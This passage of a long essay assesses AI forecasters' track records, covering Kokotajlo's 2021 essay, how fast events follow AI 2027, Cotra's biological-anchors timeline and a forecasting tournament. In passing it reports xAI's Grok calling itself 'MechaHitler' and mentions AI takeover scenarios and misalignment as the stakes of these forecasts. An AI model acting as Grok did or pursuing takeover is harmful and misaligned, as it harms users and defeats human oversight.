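One person grading for an hour can show that the story was broadly on course and became less accurate with each year, but not whether the right average is 1.2 or 1.5, or how Kokotajlo compares with forecasters whom nobody has graded in the same way. The 19 hits also share causes, so they are much weaker evidence than 19 independent successes would be.

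### Propaganda, chip factories and video games

Kokotajlo's largest error was about politics. In the essay, governments and campaigns use AI to find out which messages change opinions, and chatbots nudge users towards approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment system.

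Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this". Elon Musk bought Twitter and Donald Trump founded Truth Social, but left and right still share most of the internet. He suggested that he had extrapolated from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be moderating in favour of the left, and that the companies then stopped or changed sides. He also said that AI propaganda might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone noticing, since the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. That is possible, but the same defence would work for almost any prediction about secret influence, and he did conclude that he was probably wrong. Collier noted that many other people, including some AI sceptics, had the same fear in 2021; Kokotajlo's best predictions were ones that most people disagreed with.

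He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as the industry opened "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). The LessWrong grader found seven that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier asked whether people who expect fast AI progress tend to forget how long it takes to build things. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had also predicted no self-driving cars and too few chatbot users. He is right that his errors go in both directions, since Waymo was already selling driverless rides in 2023. But construction speed matters more for *AI 2027*, in which AI automates most of the economy by about 2029.

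The essay's prediction about Diplomacy was wrong about how AI assistants would be trained, though people often treat it as a mistake about timing, as Alexander did. In the essay, companies train language models to play Diplomacy and then many other games, and this training turns chatbots into assistants that can carry out tasks. Real companies mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research, and Kokotajlo called his own account "totally wrong". He hadn't considered how expensive it is for a model to process a video game, or how little extra money a company would earn from a chatbot that plays Minecraft.

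Kokotajlo's prediction of useful AI assistants around 2026 earns full marks for the outcome but not for the explanation he gave.

When Collier asked how he had done it, Kokotajlo said that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text can be made to chat, then to think at length, then to use tools and work with other copies of itself. He felt he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". If that is right, his record is better evidence that he can predict what will happen next in AI than that he can predict when, and most of the argument about *AI 2027* is over timing.

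### What insiders expected in 2021

In 2025 a LessWrong reader asked Kokotajlo whether his predictions had been unusually good, or whether he had paid attention to the right subject early and then made fairly ordinary ones. Kokotajlo replied that he knew of no better way to make good predictions than that. He remembered people at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that the essay seemed about right, so it surprised them less than it did everyone else.

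These are memories from four years later, recalled by the person with the most interest in the answer, but they fit the low difficulty scores. The essay also used Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of how fast training would become cheaper, so parts of it came directly from other people's published work.

Serious forecasters outside the AI companies seem to have expected much less progress. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and the crowd on forecasting sites had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) quotes this in a history of the team's forecasts. At the time, Lifland expected human-level AI around 2050.

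Kokotajlo probably deserves credit for noticing what a small group of insiders believed, agreeing with it and writing it down in public. That was very useful to outsiders in 2021, but it is less useful now that thousands of people follow AI closely. A reader who questioned him found the early part of *AI 2027* quite ordinary. Kokotajlo guessed that two thirds of that reaction came from the reader having learned more since 2021, and one third from the new scenario being more cautious.

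Collier found the old essay's accuracy frightening because of what *AI 2027* predicts next, and she asked Kokotajlo how far it should move her towards believing him. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. The essay looked more years ahead, but *AI 2027* covers more changes in the technology, including AIs that learn continuously, new designs to replace today's neural networks, and a period in which AI research speeds itself up. The essay's accuracy is little evidence that he can predict changes like these, because it didn't include any of them.

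### How fast events are following *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) included many more numbers than the earlier essay, partly so that people could check them. In February 2026, two of its authors graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. They concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

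| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top AI company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among American companies |

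*AI 2027*'s SWE-bench forecast was poor, but respondents to a survey of AI forecasters made the same mistake, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025. The respondents also expected AI companies' revenue to be only about half of what the companies actually earned, so *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was unusually good.

For one measure, the grade depends on what counts as the prediction. METR estimates how long a coding task can be, in hours of human work, for AI models to still succeed at it 80% of the time. Kokotajlo and his coauthors had published a graph of how this length would grow, but it contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed and 104% as fast as their model implied for a world like *AI 2027*. The 104% figure is better for judging the model, but the 66% figure seems fairer for judging what they told the public, because readers saw the graph.

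The choice of average matters even more. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions separately gives 75%, and the middle one is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven ran at 95% of the predicted pace, while eight others, spread over four more categories, ran at 57%. (These numbers are invented.) Then

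$$\frac{7 \times 95 + 8 \times 57}{15} \approx 75\% \qquad \frac{95 + 4 \times 57}{5} \approx 65\%$$

The forecasters preferred the lower average because they consider computing power less important than what AI can do with it. This seems right, and their choice made their own scenario look worse.

In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the first 21 months would take 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months. The table applies the same calculation to the other averages.

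| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the last date by a year and a half. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for this, they put the two events in mid-2028 and mid-2030.

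### Grading your own story

The authors were less strict about predictions without numbers, most of which they considered on schedule. They had written that programmers would give AI agents instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. They found that this wasn't especially common, but decided "the spirit of the prediction" was correct because agents were working more independently. They also included a description of how companies train AI to follow written principles, though they admitted this was already true when they published.

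*AI 2027* predicted that AI models in normal use would cause no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors called this a potential counterexample, but a footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users encouraged, and users had partly encouraged Grok. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noticed a bigger gap. The scenario's disaster depends on whether a model is "aligned", and nobody can yet grade a claim about that the way anyone can check a revenue figure.

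Outsiders haven't been stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. That is too generous, since no model reached 85% on SWE-bench in 2025. Even if the finding were right, five months of the story would have taken six, which is about 83% of the predicted pace, and the delay would keep growing at that rate.

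FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and real events. In the scenario, AI becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and the leading company keeps a model to itself in January 2027. In April 2026, nine months earlier than in the scenario, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws.

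Other parallels were looser. In the scenario, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. The author compared this with the US government's attempt to blacklist Anthropic after a dispute over military use of its models. These events are quite different, and a reader who counts them as a match could find parallels for many stories. The author admitted having no way to measure how many details were right, and noted that China had played a much smaller part than in the scenario.

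Self-grading is most useful when the forecast and the result are both numbers, because anyone can repeat the grading, and the authors published a spreadsheet for this purpose. It can also show whether authors admit errors, as these two did. It is weak evidence that a story without numbers is on course, because the people who wrote the story also decide what its spirit was.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

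By July 2026 the authors' preliminary estimate of the pace had risen from 65% to about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included and how they were averaged.

Some of that increase may come from changes in the list. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one, which had done poorly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had done well. There were reasons to drop old predictions, but the February and August figures don't measure quite the same thing. The update also lists new misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and AI companies had not reached the predicted level of security. The largest numerical error was in predicting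 public attention to AI, though the update expresses doubt that the survey chosen to measure it was a good one.

The measure that changed most was how much AI speeds up AI research. In February it had scored only 17%. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors said the low score was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point. They had written *AI 2027* before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Suppose they had thought that AI made research 15% faster in early 2025 and would make it 30% faster by the end of the year, but now believe the real figures were 5% and 15%. The speedup would have tripled, but only to the level they originally assumed for early 2025. AI Futures Project (2026) said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

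In November 2026, METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In *AI 2027*, that speedup comes five months later.

By this estimate, the world was ahead of the scenario on a measure where it had been far behind in February. Much of the change probably reflects better information rather than a sudden jump, since the earlier estimates relied on surveys and guesses. The new figure is also uncertain, and METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration, its own effect could range from about 1.2 to 2.4 times, and at the lower end the five-month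 lead would probably disappear.

### The year in the title

Many people have read *AI 2027* as a confident prediction that AI will become superhuman, and perhaps destroy humanity, in 2027. On that reading, its authors staked their credibility on one year, then retreated in 2025 by giving later dates. The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, and other newspapers ran similar stories.

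AI Futures Project replied that the authors had never been confident of 2027. They considered it the most likely single year, but their medians were later. A forecaster's most likely year can be well before their median. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance to AI arriving before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over later years. Their most likely year is 2027 and their median is the end of 2029, but they give an 80% chance that AI won't arrive in 2027. Some journalists compared the authors' old most likely year with a newer median-based estimate, which made the delay look longer than it was. Some also mistook Lifland's later dates for Kokotajlo's.

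On the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), Lifland described the scenario as a trade-off between detail and plausibility. He said it was meant to be as plausible as possible for such a detailed story, and that a specific story can be worth writing even if it is unlikely.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors are right about what they believed, and Alexander gave the later median in *Introducing AI 2027* on the day they published the scenario. But they made the misunderstanding easy. The introduction calls the scenario "our best guess" and says "Our goal is predictive accuracy". They added a note about the medians to the top of the page only in November 2025, more than seven months later, and have conceded not reporting the old medians very prominently. Readers of Kokotajlo's earlier work had another reason to be confused, because he had subtitled the first essay, posted as kokotajlod (2021),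 "Daniel's median future".

The table shows when each of them expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work. The oldest figures are rough because Kokotajlo and Lifland worked them out from forecasts of slightly different things.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
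| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No record |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since November 2020. The changes newspapers reported were small compared with the 40 years it had moved before then. Lifland's median moved much further, mostly towards Kokotajlo's.

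During 2025 both men moved their dates later, because they had corrected their model and AI had progressed somewhat more slowly than they expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI was improving faster at long coding tasks. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how good AI must be to replace programmers, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. FutureSearch's forecast for superhuman coding changed much less over the same year, from 2032 to 2031.

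It is reasonable to change a forecast after learning something new. A critic should worry more about a forecaster whose date slips by a year every year, and these dates have moved both ways. Kokotajlo and his coauthors may still be too sure of themselves between changes. In August 2026 they wrote that they felt somewhat more confident, and Kokotajlo was struck that three methods had given him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would have been. METR's estimate came less than three months later. Even the version of their model with the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

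Their new forecast is bolder than the one in *AI 2027*. All of the authors now think an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months, though Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Because Christiano and the authors were reacting to the same METR report, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

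The authors spent months explaining that 2027 was never a confident prediction, then subtitled their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They now consider that year more likely than not, so critics will have a better case than they had in 2025 if it passes without a superhuman AI researcher. But the forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, so nobody will be able to grade it if companies and governments slow down as the authors are urging.

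## Ajeya Cotra's timeline forecast and the cost of a well-known miss

Kokotajlo took some of the numbers in his 2021 essay from Ajeya Cotra, whose best-known forecast now looks about twenty years too late to many people who follow AI. In a 2020 draft report at Open Philanthropy, her median estimate for the arrival of *transformative AI* was around 2050. She defined this as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would require the world economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year.

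### From brains to a date

Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train transformative AI by brute force. She first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody had built transformative AI, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to count the computation that goes into making a brain. She called these measures "biological anchors". The table gives the median estimates and weights from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

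| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as powerful as a brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
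| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with tasks of up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same again, with tasks of up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | No estimate | 10% |

The "horizon" is roughly how long a system has to work before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. Cotra considered this her largest source of uncertainty.

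She then projected how much computation a developer could afford. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would jump to $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Multiplying the yearly rates after 2025 gives the growth in *effective computation*, which is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it:

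$$2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2} \approx 1.32 \times 1.32 \times 1.41 \approx 2.5$$

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The medium-horizon anchor is about 300 billion times higher. At 2.5-fold growth a year, developers would close that gap in 29 years, by 2049. In Cotra's full model, spending grew faster at first and progress later ran into limits, but the result was similar: a 50% chance by 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

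### The numbers that were wrong

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right about most of the things her critics attacked. AI did improve mainly because companies used more computation, and she came close on both spending and hardware prices. Her largest error was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year.

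Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, than at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

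The simple calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how much each error matters.

| Assumption | Growth in effective computation per year | Year when developers can afford 3 × 10³⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5-fold | 2049 |
| Same, but with the image classifier paper's rate for algorithms | 3.1-fold | 2043 |
| Same, but with algorithms improving by 200% a year | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
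| Alexander's figure for actual growth | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

Alexander wrote that Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth a year. This may be a mistake, since he gives the same figure for the actual growth in physical computation, before counting improvements in algorithms. A figure of about 2.5 fits Cotra's stated rates, and John Crox used it in *Takeoff speeds update*, the 2025 recalculation that Alexander relied on.

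In 2023, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson published a successor to her model that also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. It predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by around 2040, and Crox's update of it predicts about 2030. Alexander attributed the change to correcting the growth rates, but that correction alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the AI models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and calculated from this that full automation would take 2 × 10³² operations rather than 10³⁶. This 5,000-fold reduction would have moved the date to 2032 by itself.

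Alexander is a bit too kind when he concludes that one bad parameter ruined a good forecast, because the estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs may also have been far too high. Nobody can check that estimate until someone builds the AI.

Some readers had spotted the problem with algorithms early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed, and that the model was overconfident because it treated important rates as fixed numbers. He thought transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040. Cotra (2022) moved her own median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. A commenter on that update asked whether she still expected efficiency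 to double only every two and a half years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year, though even that estimate would have been too slow.

### The case against half-forgiving it

A critic soon replied to Alexander that Cotra's method deserved no credit, even with better numbers. When someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. Multiplying guesses doesn't work if one of them has nothing to do with the question. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the critic thought a method that produced such a number had no connection to reality.

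Alexander had already answered this objection by pointing out that the extreme anchors cancel out. The critic compared this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth by balancing a small chance that Christ returns and ends all work against a small chance that aliens share their technology. No prime minister would trust that economist again, the critic argued, even if the average looked sensible.

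The evolution anchor, where the worms appear, had little effect on the forecast date. It has a weight of 10% and presumably adds almost nothing to the chance of transformative AI before 2050. Removing it and scaling up the other weights would raise that chance from 47% to about 52% and move the median by only a few years.

The critic also thought Yudkowsky had been right about the reason. In a 2021 reply to Cotra, Yudkowsky had argued that developers would reach advanced AI by some route she couldn't model, so her estimates of computation wouldn't apply. The critic's example was training models to reason at length before answering, which made GPT-5 much better than GPT-4 even though GPT-5 took only about twice as much computation to train. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter disagreed, saying that longer reasoning had given the industry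 about two years of progress almost for free but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

Current forecasts suggest Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but his reasoning has proved less accurate. In the same reply, he said that a much larger version of GPT-3, trained the same way, would probably level off at not much better than GPT-4. Today's systems use new training methods, but they are still large neural networks that improve with more computation, which is closer to what Cotra expected.

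### The argument over Open Philanthropy

In December 2025 Yudkowsky publicly asked whether Open Philanthropy had let bad forecasts determine how it spent its money. He believed the organization had promoted two views over better ones: that advanced AI was probably more than thirty years away, and that the chance of AI ruining everything was below 10%. His examples were Cotra's report and one by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who had put the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky said Open Philanthropy staff had told him these views would affect whether his own institute got funding, so he had a personal stake in the dispute.

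He said he would not be impressed by evidence that Open Philanthropy had tolerated dissent. He wanted to know whether anyone with shorter timelines and higher risk estimates had been able to direct large amounts of money before ChatGPT came out.

People who had worked at or with Open Philanthropy replied that they had. Many staff had median timelines under thirty years and thought the risk was above 10%. One person's impression was that most of the AI safety money went to projects aimed at scenarios where AI arrives earlier and is more dangerous, partly because staff thought they could do more about those. Another said that Davidson's model, with its shorter timelines, had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. Open Philanthropy didn't publish it until two months after ChatGPT's release because adding features, getting feedback and checking the model took a year.

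Yudkowsky answered that funders who think a danger is distant tend to pay for papers that do more harm than good. He also suspected that forecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. Someone pointed out in reply that superforecasters had been much more cautious than Open Philanthropy. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest training runs of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025.

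Yudkowsky has a fairly good case about the report's promotion. Cotra asked people not to share *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) widely when she posted it, because its conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". But Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the organisation, explained the method to a general audience in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*. In late 2021 he wrote that it influenced his timelines more than anything else except trust in other people, and his own median was about 2060, even later than Cotra's.

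The replies are better evidence about funding than Yudkowsky's view from outside, but they rely mostly on the memories of people who were defending their own work or their friends'. One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. If that was common, both sides could be right, because the organisation could have acted on short timelines while outsiders heard mainly about long ones.

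### Did Yudkowsky's own dates do better?

Several people objected that Yudkowsky's own predictions might end up looking worse than Cotra's. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that advanced AI would take "surprisingly long from here". He added that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". Such a child would start kindergarten in about September 2028.

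A commenter treated "a fair chance" as even odds, which would give Yudkowsky a median of late 2028 for human extinction. This reads a lot of precision into a grim joke, and Yudkowsky was apparently not entirely serious about the Caplan bet either, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. But he has also bet on the prediction market Manifold that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, at odds of up to 40%, and in 2021 he acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's implied dates will turn out worse than Cotra's published ones if AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, and considered this about as likely as not.

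Yudkowsky replied that "You can do better by saying 'I don't know'" than by saying many wrong things. He said he had argued in 2021 that neither he nor Cotra knew the date, and that he had called her estimate too late only because people may fairly ask a critic which way an estimate is wrong. Others thought he couldn't fairly claim to have said only that, because he had repeatedly attacked people with medians around 2050 and had seldom criticised people who expected AI very soon.

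Admitting ignorance is better than trusting a bad model, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether to plan for ten years or forty. A published model also lets other people replace the numbers they disagree with. Kokotajlo remembers changing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he believed and getting a median of about 2030. During 2020, the year she posted the draft, he shortened his median timeline by twenty years. He called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines.

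Yudkowsky took this as proof that the model was useless. If it can produce either 2030 or 2050, he said, people must be starting with an intuition and then looking for numbers that match. Kokotajlo agreed that intuition plays a central role, but remembered his own changing as he worked with the model. He couldn't have learned from the spreadsheet which numbers to believe, but he did learn which beliefs led to which dates. Crox and Alexander later used it to find out what had gone wrong, and a joke about kindergarten can't be examined in that way.

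### Twenty years or two bits

Although the medians were twenty years apart, Cotra had published a whole distribution, which included a real chance of early arrival. Her model gave about an 8% chance before 2030 and 17% by 2036, and her own rounded figure for 2036 was 15%. These were the chances that someone could afford the training, so the chances that someone would have built the AI were slightly lower.

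Suppose human-level AI arrives by 2030, and compare someone who gave this 40% with someone who gave it 10%. The bolder forecaster leads by

$$\log_2 \frac{0.40}{0.10} = 2 \text{ bits}$$

and if it doesn't arrive, the cautious one leads by log₂(0.90 / 0.60), or about 0.6 bits. Two bits is twice what Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad bet. It would move a reader who had trusted the two equally to 80% confidence in the bolder one. That is a substantial penalty, but it still leaves a one in five chance that the cautious forecaster understands AI better.

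Ranking forecasters by their medians can also put them in the wrong order. The table uses figures Epoch AI collected from several forecasts, and the last two columns show how many bits each forecast would gain or lose against Cotra's 2020 model.

| Forecast | Median | Chance before 2030 | If AI arrives before 2030 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | 2052 | 8% | 0 | 0 |
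| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 2059 | 12% | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 2040 | 15% | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Samotsvety, a group of forecasters | 2043 | 28% | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 29% | +1.9 | −0.4 |

The surveyed researchers' median was seven years later than that of Cotra's model, but their forecast would score better if AI arrives before 2030 because they gave more probability to the next few years. Cotra's 2022 median was almost the same as Metaculus's, but Metaculus put the chance of AI before 2030 nearly twice as high as she did. The comparison is rough because these forecasters did not all answer at the same time or define AI the same way.

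Yudkowsky doesn't accept that a small early probability excuses a late median. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within a week. He is right about the effect on an audience, since people remember "2050" and forget the 10%. But the comparison assumes that everyone can already see the ship sinking. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so nobody can score either of them yet. For now, the case against her 2050 median depends on other forecasts, including her own later one. By 2025 her median was 2031 or 2032 for a somewhat weaker kind of AI.

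### Third out of 421

Cotra has done much better over short periods. She came third among 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. When she graded her own forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, so she doesn't always expect AI progress to be slow.

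Her worst mistake was predicting that three leading AI companies would have a combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion by December 2025. The survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. They had given her a starting figure of about $4.5 billion, which was probably too low. If she had applied the same growth to a better estimate of $6.4 billion, she would have predicted about $24 billion.

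In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI model would have even odds of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours. She publicly abandoned that forecast within about two months, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and she now expected more than 100 by December. Forecasters rarely correct themselves so promptly, which helps explain why people still trust her. But the January forecast also underestimated AI progress, as her 2050 forecast had.

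### Too slow and too fast

Cotra's career has continued despite the miss. 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra transformative AI crunch time* introduces her as "very influential in AI circles", partly because of her work on timelines. Even Yudkowsky blamed the organisation that paid for the report more than he blamed her.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a comparable error in the other direction. In 1988 he used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits him, along with Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, with pioneering the method that Cotra developed. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that the 1988 forecast looked impressive for its time. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Moravec's first date and Cotra's will each be wrong by twenty years. Cotra's would be the worse miss, because she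 made her forecast only ten years before 2030 and Moravec made his 42 years before.

Neither of them lost much credibility, and two people are too few to show whether one kind of error generally does more damage. Different audiences do seem to punish different errors. People who worry about AI risk are hardest on forecasts that were too slow, because they think those forecasts led others to waste years they could have spent preparing. Newspapers were quicker to mock *AI 2027* for apparently moving its dates back. Yudkowsky expected that scenario's title to hurt its authors' credibility once 2027 came.

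Forecasts that put AI milestones too early also fail on a known date. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%, but gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Anyone will be able to check Anthropic's prediction within months. Cotra's critics have had to judge her forecast 24 years before its median date, and if AI progress stalls, some of their criticism will turn out to have been wrong.

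## Who has been accurate about AI, and whether that shows whose risk estimates to trust

Cotra's median forecast of 2050 looks slow today, but forecasters with much better general forecasting records expected even less from AI than she did. The best evidence for this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

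By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute to show the probability each group had given to four AI results that occurred. It also shows how far the experts lead under the log score.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
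| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.8 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |
| Average probability, total lead | 9.7% | 24.6% | 6.0 |

If the four results had been independent, the experts' six-bit lead would mean they gave the whole set 64 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But all four resulted from improvements in language models. If the results had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only 1.6 independent results, and the lead would shrink to about 2.4 bits. The experts didn't do well either, since they gave each result less than a 50% chance.

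The Olympiad figure may also understate how well the superforecasters did. Someone who checked the tournament's original report found that the superforecasters' 5th percentile date for a gold medal was 2025, which suggests a probability of about 5%. At 5%, the experts' lead on the question falls from 1.9 bits to 0.8.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The AI experts and the climate experts were presumably different people, but both groups expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on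 AI and less accurate on these climate questions.

Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same about political experts. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly, and both rules do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend.

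### What worried forecasters expected of 2025

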